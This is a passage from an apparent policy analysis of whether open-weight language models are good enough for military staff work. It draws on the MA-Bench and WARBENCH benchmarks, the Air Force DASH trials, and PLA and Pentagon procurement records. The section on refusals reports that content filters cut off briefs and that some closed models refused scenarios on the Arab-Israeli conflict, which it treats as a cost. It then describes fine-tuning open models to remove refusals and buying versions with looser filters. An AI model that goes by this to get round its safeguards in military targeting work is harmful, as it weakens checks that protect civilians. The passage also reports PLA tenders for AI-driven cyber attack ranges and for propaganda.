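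Contracts are a partial exception, because a stronger model might notice contradictions that a busy contracting officer could miss, such as a 60-page draft that promises spare parts in one clause and excludes them in another. Current open-weight models may also find many such contradictions, but no published military test measures how many.

A stronger model helps more with finishing a job than with drafting a text, because a small improvement in reliability matters more over many steps. The Army now uses CamoGPT to test agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with other software. An agent might read a soldier's receipts, find the travel rules, fill in the claim, submit it and answer the finance office's questions. An army with a weaker model can have a clerk approve each claim before the agent submits it, which takes a few minutes. This check probably makes sense with a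 stronger model too, because an agent that misreads one rule may repeat the mistake in a thousand claims before anyone notices.

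## Mission analysis and courses of action

When an American planning staff receives a new order, it first works out what problem it has to solve. In this step, called mission analysis, the staff reads the order, the intelligence reports, the list of available forces and the commander's first guidance, and writes a brief that defines the problem. It then draws up courses of action, the candidate plans from which the commander chooses.

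Take an invented order: "Evacuate 800 foreign nationals from the port of Sarn by Friday. Do not enter the naval base." The brief might contain these entries:

| Part of the brief | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specified task | Something the order tells the force to do | Evacuate 800 people |
| Implied task | Something the order doesn't mention but the mission requires | Screen and feed the evacuees while they wait |
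| Constraint | Something the force must do | Finish by Friday |
| Restraint | Something the force must not do | Enter the naval base |
| Fact | Something the staff can rely on | The port has one working pier |
| Assumption | Something the staff must take as true to keep planning | The pier will still work on Thursday |
| Information requirement | Something the commander must know before a decision | Whether the militia will close the coast road |
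| Risk | Something that could harm the mission or the force | A storm could keep the ships at sea |

The brief also restates the mission in one sentence.

A clerk could copy the deadline from the order, but the entry about the coast road takes judgment. An officer has to notice that most evacuees will come by that road, that the militia could close it, that helicopters are the only alternative, and that somebody must request them by Wednesday. These facts may be in different documents, none of which mentions a decision on Wednesday. If the staff misses the need for that decision, nothing in the brief will look wrong, and every later plan will depend on the road.

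### How MA-Bench grades a brief

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this task. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which built Defense Llama. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places, each with 10 to 12 documents such as an order, an intelligence summary, legal annexes and a country study. The longest set is about 243,000 characters, or roughly 60,000 tokens. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures contradict each other, as in a real headquarters.

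In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. The staff must also plan for operations ashore and regime change, which the force may carry out only if the national leadership later approves.

Each model writes a brief of at most 3,000 words covering 12 parts of mission analysis. Good briefs can differ a great deal, so the experts wrote a checklist for each scenario instead of a single reference answer. The checklists contain 1,257 yes-or-no items, of which 1,100 describe something a good brief should include and 157 describe a specific mistake.

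About a third of the items concern something a single document states, another third require the model to combine several facts, and the remaining 451 require an inference that no document contains. One of these is whether the Gulf Guardian brief notes that the staff must keep the regime-change plans separate from the protection of civilians, because Cuba, Russia and China would otherwise present the whole operation as an invasion.

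The experts weighted each item by importance. A requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, and a wrong move costs 5 or 9. The score is:

(points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) ÷ points for all requirements

The paper illustrates this with three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, for a total of 16, and one wrong move that subtracts 9.

- A brief that meets the first two and avoids the mistake scores (9 + 5) ÷ 16 = 0.875.
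- A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) ÷ 16 = 0.44.
- A brief that meets none and makes the mistake scores −9 ÷ 16 = −0.56.

A real checklist has 74 to 170 items, so a single mistake lowers the score much less than in this example. One of the 9-point mistakes is stating as fact that an Iranian proxy was responsible for something when the intelligence summary gives this only as a moderate-confidence assessment.

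OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at its high reasoning setting, graded the briefs. It had the checklist but not the scenario documents, and it gave no partial credit. Every model wrote at least three briefs per scenario.

### Open models among the closed ones

The table shows 12 of the 20 models. Each score has a margin of error of about ±0.08. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the briefs a second time.

| Model | Score | Score from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrong moves per brief |
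|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, closed | 0.574 | 0.597 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6, closed | 0.540 | 0.545 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, closed | 0.514 | 0.549 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3, open | 0.505 | 0.522 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, closed | 0.485 | 0.532 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3, open | 0.481 | 0.541 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, closed | 0.460 | 0.496 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, closed | 0.428 | 0.471 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4, closed | 0.370 | 0.402 | 4.6 |
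| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open | 0.359 | 0.393 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed | 0.340 | 0.365 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, open | 0.302 | 0.341 | 4.5 |

GLM-5.3 came fourth and Kimi K3 sixth, with OpenAI's flagship between them. The margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring models, but the best open-weight models clearly belong among the strong closed ones on this test. The choice of model matters more than whether its weights are public. GLM-5.3 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, by 0.146, about twice Muse Spark's lead over GLM-5.3.

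A small headquarters with limited hardware would benefit less from these results, because Gemma 4 31B, the open model in the table that it could most easily run, came last of all 20 models.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got only 62 per cent of the checklist items right. Newer or larger models still did better in most of the families tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than the older GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.12 higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Mission analysis therefore shows no sign yet of a sufficiency threshold, so a state that gave up frontier training would probably miss some improvement in this task.

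Giving the same model more computing power doesn't seem to be a substitute. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Reasoning text grew ten- to a hundredfold where the developers reported it, but no model's score changed by more than 0.08, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

### What the models leave out

Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs included 58 per cent of the points stated in one document, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those that required an inference. Every model showed this decline.

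The models were good at listing what the force must and must not do, meeting 72 per cent of the requirements on this. They met only 31 per cent of the requirements on what the commander needs to know and 38 per cent of those on upcoming decisions and the places to watch. In the Sarn example, a typical model would probably report the Friday deadline and miss the Wednesday decision about helicopters.

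Briefs that failed a requirement usually did so by leaving out the required point. A keyword search of the judge's explanations classified 60 per cent of these failures as omissions and under 2 per cent as false or unsupported statements. It couldn't classify another 28 per cent, so the true share of omissions may be higher.

One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian left out a fact and missed an inference. The documents name seven governments that offered help, including Jamaica and Colombia. The brief cited the right paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners", so an officer could not tell from it which embassies to call. It also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold on power.

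A staff could recover the missing names by having a model write several briefs and merging their lists of governments, since another of the model's briefs on the same scenario named all seven. This would also work with an open-weight model, though Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't test it. But merging wouldn't supply an inference that none of the drafts contains.

Models also made three to five mistakes per brief, about half of them serious. They made the most in the section on known facts, where they made 44 per cent of the mistakes on the checklist, for example by treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest overall, 3.1 per brief, while Kimi K3 made 5.0. A commander might therefore prefer Astra to Kimi K3, even though their total scores are nearly equal.

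### How far to trust these scores

Four planners with formal training in joint operations graded the same 190 items, taken from ten briefs, as the judge model, GPT-5.6. Average agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is full agreement), was 0.43 among the planners and 0.40 between the judge and the planners. So GPT-5.6 grades much like another planner would, but planners often disagree about whether a brief meets a requirement. Agreement was worst on the wrong moves, partly because the wording of those items confused graders, so the measured difference between Astra and Kimi K3 is less certain than it appears.

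GPT-5.6 graded other OpenAI models and could have favoured them. To check, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared its scores with those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and, for some briefs, Claude Opus 5. No judge favoured its own developer's models by more than 0.03. Gemini ranked Kimi K3 fourth and GLM-5.3 sixth, so the finding about open models doesn't depend on using GPT-5.6 as the judge.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no human staff wrote a brief for comparison. Writing one takes a team a week or more, and the researchers spent their experts' time on the checklists instead. Even a competent staff limited to 3,000 words might score well below 1, so the gap between the models and human staff may be smaller than the gap between the models' scores and 1. Also, no planner read a whole brief alongside the documents to judge how useful it was. A model that finds half the important points in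 a few minutes could be valuable to a staff that checks and extends its work, but dangerous if the staff assumes the list is complete.

The word limit may also hide a lead for the best closed model. Software discarded everything after the first 3,000 words, and 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs ran over that length. Without the limit, Opus 5 rose from third place to first, with a score of 0.699. Models gained 0.098 on average. If GLM-5.3 gained that much, it would score about 0.60, clearly behind Opus 5. On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 0.115 to 0.069, because the older model gained more from the text that had been cut. The limit makes sense for a commander with little time, but a staff officer using the model for a first draft would prefer the longer text.

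The test covers one step of planning in American doctrine. It can't show how well any model would serve a Chinese or Russian staff, or whether a model that defines the problem well also produces good plans.

### Why WARBENCH found a wider gap

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the next stage, choosing what to do. The researchers turned 136 engagements from wars since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models for a course of action in each. Judge models scored each plan out of 10, with up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting the force's own soldiers. The researchers converted the total to a decision-quality score from 0 to 1. They also measured how often plans respected the laws of war when a legal limit applied.

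| Model | Decision quality, open country or desert | Decision quality, cities | Legal limits respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, closed | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, closed | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, open | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, open | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
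| Llama 4 Maverick, open | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini, open | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, open | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, open | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three closed models beat all the open ones, and the gap was wider in cities, where civilians and protected buildings complicate the decision.

The dates explain part of the disagreement with MA-Bench. Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 0.06 across all WARBENCH scenarios, but scored slightly below DeepSeek's later V4-Pro on MA-Bench. This is consistent with an open developer catching up with a closed model after some months, though the two tests measure different things.

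The tasks also differ. A WARBENCH scenario requires one plan for a local fight, with a few important considerations to balance. An MA-Bench brief has to cover over a hundred points, so it may reward thoroughness more than tactical sense. Open models could match closed ones at planning a local fight and still trail them at writing such a brief.

The judges are a further weakness. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the plans and also competed, and their scores were averaged. If each favoured its own answers, two closed models and one open model benefited. Favouritism can't account for the whole gap, because Gemini beat DeepSeek without being a judge. The detailed check against human experts covered only legal violations in 27 scenarios, and the experts who designed the checklists were specialists in military law, so it is largely unknown whether officers would agree with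 the tactical scores.

The results are also surprisingly consistent, with the nine models finishing in the same order in all 11 groups of scenarios that the paper reports, including one with only 12 scenarios. DeepSeek and Qwen are often only one or two hundredths apart, and scores that close would normally change places sometimes. The paper gives no margins of error that might help explain this.

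MA-Bench is the better guide to current open models, because it is newer, planners checked its judge, and the researchers released every verdict. WARBENCH is more useful for very small models. The three at the bottom of its table have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and they often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Compressing the weights to save memory made these models perform even worse. Two of the three date from 2024, so newer small models may do better. EdgeRunner's test doesn't show whether they do, because it covered only knowledge of doctrine.

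One of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers shows how a fluent plan can fail. Government soldiers in a besieged capital need to reopen a road. Rebels hold a building next to a crowded maternity hospital, and a dust storm has grounded the government's helicopters. The model proposed a fake radio message warning the rebels of a helicopter attack, although they could see the storm. It organized 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams. To protect the hospital, it forbade tank fire at the building, but it told the snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel trucks, which could have exploded beside the hospital.

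Conflicting reports lowered even the best model's score more than switching to an open-weight model would have. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete reports, about 0.13 more than DeepSeek-V3.2, but its score fell to 0.48 when Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with conflicting reports. When details were missing instead, models often fell back on comparing troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one version and ignore the other. A staff can reduce this second problem by marking which reports conflict before giving them to a model.

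### What refusals cost

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 50 briefs for MA-Bench, and its developer's content filter cut off nine of them in mid-sentence without explanation. The nine were all five briefs on one crisis, Jagged Anvil, and four of the five on another, Pacific Harrier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments, and the model scored 0.428 overall. Without those nine briefs it would have scored 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5.

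The average understates the problem, because a staff facing the Jagged Anvil crisis would have had no usable brief. But none of the other 19 models, including the other closed ones, had a brief cut off, so this is a problem with particular closed models and filters.

Refusals were more common in WARBENCH, perhaps because its scenarios call directly for plans to attack people. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 of the 136 scenarios, while the large open models refused between four and seven each. The closed models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although those were just as violent. Refusing more often didn't make a model's answers more lawful. GPT-5.4 Pro refused over twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and broke legal limits more often when it answered.

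A headquarters could work around a model that always refused questions about targets more easily than one whose refusals depended on which country the crisis was in. With an open-weight model, the staff can find such refusals in peacetime and fine-tune the model to remove them. A defence ministry might instead negotiate access to a version of a closed model with looser filters. Neither study tested such a version, so the refusal rates apply to the ordinary service.

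### Trials of machine-made plans

The US Air Force has compared planning software with its own officers in a series of experiments called DASH. The software does a narrower job than a staff does in mission analysis, because the organisers give it a defined problem and it returns courses of action.

In the second experiment, in 2025, teams had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. But Major General Robert Claude said some of the software's plans would not work. Its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and an officer needs experience to spot them.

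The Air Force's own account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, is more positive and says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be right if the people made mistakes too. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

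Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A planner who spent a minute on each solution would need about five hours to read those for a single problem, so the speed helps only if the software can also pick out the few plans worth reading.

According to an official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, people in the third experiment (September 2025) took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

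That comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' rates. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave the human planners problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and replaced their usual classified data with unfamiliar approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the human planners often forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them.

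Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told DVIDS that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The results are good evidence that prepared software can help people who must solve an unfamiliar problem quickly. They can't show whether an open-weight model would be enough, because the Air Force named neither the companies nor the models, and conventional optimization software may have done some of the work.

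Two reports on later trials still don't give the share of plans that would have worked. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, Host (2026) quotes Ohlund on a larger experiment in May 2026, where he said early trends again showed much faster decisions but analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a joint Air Force and Space Force trial and describes how competing tools can run in one government-owned test system.

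Chinese sources name the model more often but give less evidence for their claims. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. In *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a report carried by NDTV, Reuters says it couldn't verify this. *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) describes the output as simulated scenarios, which are situations to plan for rather than plans.

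The figure for human planners is hard to believe, since it implies they spend about 17 seconds on each scenario. The system takes about five thousandths of a second. The scenarios were probably small variations on a template, with different terrain, weather or troop numbers. Running them could help test a plan against many conditions, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek can write a plan.

The PLA's National Defence University built a "virtual commander" for computer war games. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, reports that it had supreme command in games involving all branches of the PLA, but that the researchers confined it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Chen gives no measure of how well it commanded. Press reports about such projects also need checking against the original papers. The South China Morning Post reported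 that PLA researchers had tested a military AI on two Chinese commercial language models, but Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the researchers had only speculated about how such models might be used.

*IFPV* (2026), from Zhengzhou University, has no known link to the PLA, but it reports measured results. Several model-based agents turn a commander's intent into detailed actions, and a simulated enemy then tests the plan. Compared with a language model that wrote the plan in a single step, the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent. These figures come from the researchers' own simulation, but they suggest a force could improve its plans by building better software around a model it already has.

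Simulation can rule out a plan that uses more fuel than a unit has, but it helps much less with a mistake in mission analysis. If the staff at Sarn never notices that the militia could close the coast road, nobody will add the militia to the simulation, and a plan that depends on the road will pass.

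## What armed forces choose to buy

Purchasing records are some evidence of what armed forces think is good enough, including for tasks that nobody has tested on military material. An armed force that keeps ordering tools built on a model behind the frontier presumably finds that model useful, while one that pays extra for the newest model presumably expects to gain something from it.

Purchases are indirect evidence, because a buyer places an order before using the product. Open-weight models are also free, so a unit that wants DeepSeek on its network pays for servers, installation and support, and the contract price doesn't show how much the unit values the model. A unit with a good technician can download the weights itself and never appear in a purchasing record.

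### PLA requests from 2023 and 2024

The largest study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a language model to translate them into English, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text as they went.

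"AI-related" covers a great deal here, including robots, drones and virtual reality. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe concern finding ships, submarines and satellites, for which a language model is little use. But PLA units also wanted several kinds of language work:

- **Translation:** Ukrainian and English documents and images, and live translation of audio and video.
- **Open-source intelligence:** systems that gather and combine news, think-tank reports and foreign laboratory research.
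- **Summarizing:** automatic weekly and monthly reports on the material gathered.
- **Planning:** help for operational commanders in responding to major events.

The share of requests that these make up is unknown. Probasco and colleagues decided not to count by task, because some requests give too little detail and others combine several tasks. They also withhold the original documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders can't do the count themselves.

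Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the units were still testing whether the tools were good enough. Contract awards also suggest this. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of those organisations (about 22%) won more than one.

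According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If that is right, how capable a model must be to be useful may differ between armies. A model that plans about as well as an average staff officer adds little to a strong staff but could help a weak one a lot.

### The notices that name a model

The 2023 and 2024 requests predate the excitement over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Later that year, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found "dozens" of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's purchasing website posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so these are a tiny fraction of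 what the PLA buys.

Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records for an October 2025 story. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. This only partly confirms Jamestown's finding, because Jamestown had shared its report with Reuters before publication, and Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

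None of these studies sorts the tenders by task, but two other accounts describe individual notices. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) discusses several. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes more that two committees of the US House of Representatives found. The table sorts the eight notices into translation, open-source intelligence, summarizing, logistics, paperwork and mission analysis.

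| Date | Model | What the unit wanted | One of the six tasks? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network, adapted locally | Yes | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for cyber operations, with "intelligent attack" | No | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | No | McFaul and Bresnick |
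| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, extraction of key facts, answers to questions, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | Mostly | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system | Unclear | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations | No | IANS |
| Undated | DeepSeek | Control of a group of unmanned vehicles | No | McFaul and Bresnick |
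| Undated | DeepSeek | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | No | McFaul and Bresnick |

Only two of the eight clearly concern the six tasks. The true share is probably higher, because McFaul and Bresnick picked these examples while arguing for limits on chip sales to China, two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject. A drone swarm supports that argument better than a translation tool does. Some notices may also be duplicates. The two for cyber ranges both contain the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may belong to the same project.

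In the August 2025 notice, the most useful of the eight, a PLA unit wanted a single system to translate foreign text, extract the important facts and draft documents, and thought a DeepSeek model could do all three. It is unknown whether the finished system satisfied the unit.

Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents, or whether anyone had supplied the robot dogs that the PLA requested in November 2024. It could not confirm Cheung's statement that the PLA increasingly used contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. It also could not determine whether Chinese buyers had acquired the Nvidia chips named in the documents before American export controls began. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

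PLA bodies published at least a dozen tenders involving DeepSeek in the first ten months of 2025, but nobody outside China has shown how well any of the resulting tools work.

### Good enough, or just available?

A PLA unit may choose DeepSeek because it performs well enough for the task, or because it is the best model the unit can get. American developers don't sell to the PLA, and a classified network rules out any model that runs only on its developer's servers.

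NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize military software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same job inside the PLA's own networks.

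This suggests that some PLA researchers think American models still have something to offer. But the paper came out in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was already long out of date. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to generate training data for a social media filter. Neither group seems to have needed a model close to the frontier.

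Hardware also limits what the PLA can run. Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers praise DeepSeek for working on Huawei's chips, which are less advanced than Nvidia's. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest PLA contracts in the Jamestown study, builds its machines mainly around Huawei processors. A buyer of those machines may care more about whether a model runs well on them than about whether it is the best available.

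Some of the praise is hard to believe, though. One Chinese paper claims that DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy call DeepSeek-V3 more compact than R1, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, which take up hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The researchers may have had smaller versions in mind, which are well below DeepSeek's best models in capability.

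The request for 16 Nvidia chips in May 2025 is weak evidence that smaller models are enough for certain buyers. Sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the full R1 needs about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The laboratory would have had room for the full model, yet it named two much smaller ones. One of them, "DeepSeek-70B", is presumably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. However, the laboratory may have wanted the spare memory for fine-tuning or for the physics simulations themselves.

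Neither explanation accounts for why a dozen tenders were for DeepSeek and only one for Qwen. Both model families are Chinese and had public weights in 2025, so the PLA could have installed either. DeepSeek's fame probably matters. Cheung and Lau describe how Chinese writers celebrate it as a political achievement that reduces dependence on Western technology. An officer is unlikely to get into trouble for ordering such a widely admired model. Thirteen tenders are too few to settle the question, and by January 2026 at least one unit wanted servers that could run both.

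PLA researchers also have doubts about DeepSeek. According to Cheung and Lau, some complain of uneven response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions, and researchers at the artillery academy warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The doubts Cheung and Lau report all concern combat, and none is about the quality of DeepSeek's translations or office documents.

Cheung and Lau also say that Chinese police use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That would be useful evidence of what a security service finds the model good for, but the book they cite came out in 2024, before DeepSeek became popular.

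American companies are a better test of whether buyers choose open-weight models freely, since they can also buy the best closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. It attributes this to their low cost, ease of adaptation and near-frontier performance. But the companies the committees questioned, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, need models for business work, and their standards may differ from an intelligence unit's.

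McFaul and Bresnick argue from the PLA's notices that slowing down commercial laboratories would also hold back the PLA, because it uses their models. The notices do show that the PLA depends on civilian developers. But they don't show that a slowdown would hurt a unit that already has a working translation system, since that unit may not lose much if the next model never comes.

A US rule that took effect in November 2026 may soon show whether the PLA needs the newest models. It restricts the advanced computing power that overseas data centres can provide to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to such computing. If PLA units keep ordering translation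 and drafting tools at the same rate while the newest Chinese model is a year old, that would suggest they don't need a better one for those tasks. Orders for planning systems might fall sooner.

Chinese developers may also publish fewer of their best models. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen without its weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*), and China's commerce ministry has proposed restrictions on deploying "world-leading" language models abroad. The PLA could probably still get the weights directly from Alibaba, but a foreign army that relies on downloading Chinese models could not.

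### How old a model is by the time soldiers use it

The PLA's deadlines suggest how far behind the frontier its tools are on delivery. If the best open-weight model is three to eight months behind when a unit publishes its request, and the contractor takes three to six months to deliver, the finished tool is 6 to 14 months behind. The contractor could install a newer model shortly before delivery, but the unit would then have less time to test it.

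The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months in AI matters little militarily, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. It quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who says that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems.

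A force that is slow to approve new models loses little from a short lag in public models, since it wouldn't have the newest closed model in use before the public ones caught up anyway. This doesn't show that older models are sufficient. A headquarters might badly want this month's model and still be unable to get it through security approval until next year.

### Why the Pentagon buys closed models

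American purchases favor closed models, which at first looks like evidence that open-weight models are not good enough. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a single website meant to give everyone who works for it access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini, and DefenseScoop reported in January 2026 that models from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to follow. These companies' main products are all closed. The Air Force then gave up NIPRGPT, which had started out on open models, and the Marine Corps began moving away from its older tools.

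Two services that already had chatbots switched to closed commercial models once they were available. Quality was probably one reason, but NIPRGPT came from a research laboratory that was short of computing power, while Google could offer far more computing power and a support staff. A service that chose GenAI.mil got all three together, so its choice doesn't show which it valued most.

The closed models also cost very little compared with staff time. At the prices FitzGerald and colleagues used, an ordinary question to GPT-5 costs about 4 cents. If an hour of staff time costs $50, the closed model pays for itself if it saves three seconds per question, even when the alternative is free. A sensible buyer would therefore choose it for a very small improvement, so the purchase shows that the Pentagon saw some advantage in closed models, but not that the advantage was large.

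The Pentagon also can't easily choose the best open-weight models, because they are Chinese. It has put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, and Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies on national security grounds. The House committees concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. That left the Pentagon to choose between closed American models and weaker open American ones. The PLA can't buy the closed American models, so neither military has had to choose between the best open and the best closed model on equal terms.

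The Army instead kept CamoGPT as a research tool. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the tool had "gained traction in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution". Its early popularity is therefore weaker evidence that its model was good enough, because many soldiers used it for lack of a better service-wide option. The Army still values the tool's access to Army doctrine and training material. The Coast Guard has likewise kept improving its own tool, Ask Hamilton, while using GenAI.mil.

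The U.S. Army's Enterprise LLM Workspace, which is for everyday work, includes both open and closed models and offered more than 23 by January 2026. According to the Army's launch announcement, the service was due to reach SIPRNet and higher classified networks by the end of May 2025, so the Army evidently saw a use for both kinds of model in classified work.

Buyers in both countries seem to expect to change models. The Army pays for a service that offers many models, and the PLA unit that wanted a cyber range asked for a system that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". They may expect newer models to be worth having. Being able to switch also protects them, at little cost, if a supplier raises its prices or changes its licence.

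The Army's Workspace could provide much better evidence than any tender, because its users can pick from many models and their organisations pay for the tokens. One official said the Army had used it to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, the updates would have taken people 50,000 hours, or about 24 years of work for one full-time employee. The official didn't say which model was used or how many descriptions needed correcting. If the Army published which models people choose for such jobs, what they pay and how often they have to redo the work, readers could see whether users with a real choice think the best closed model is worth the extra money.

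## The military cost of forgoing frontier training

A state that joined an agreement to stop frontier training would give up models that nobody has trained yet. Most published tests compare open-weight models with the best closed models from the same period, so they give some idea of what an army would lack on the first day of a halt. They can't measure what it would lack by the fifth year, when the missing models would have had five more years of development.

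One can still write the cost as a sum over tasks:

cost = w1 × L1 + w2 × L2 + w3 × L3 + …

Each weight w is a task's share of the total military value that AI would provide if training continued, so the weights add up to 1. Each L is the fraction of a task's value that the force loses by using existing open-weight models instead of newer ones. If a newer model would be worth 100 to the translators and the open-weight one is worth 95, L is 5 per cent.

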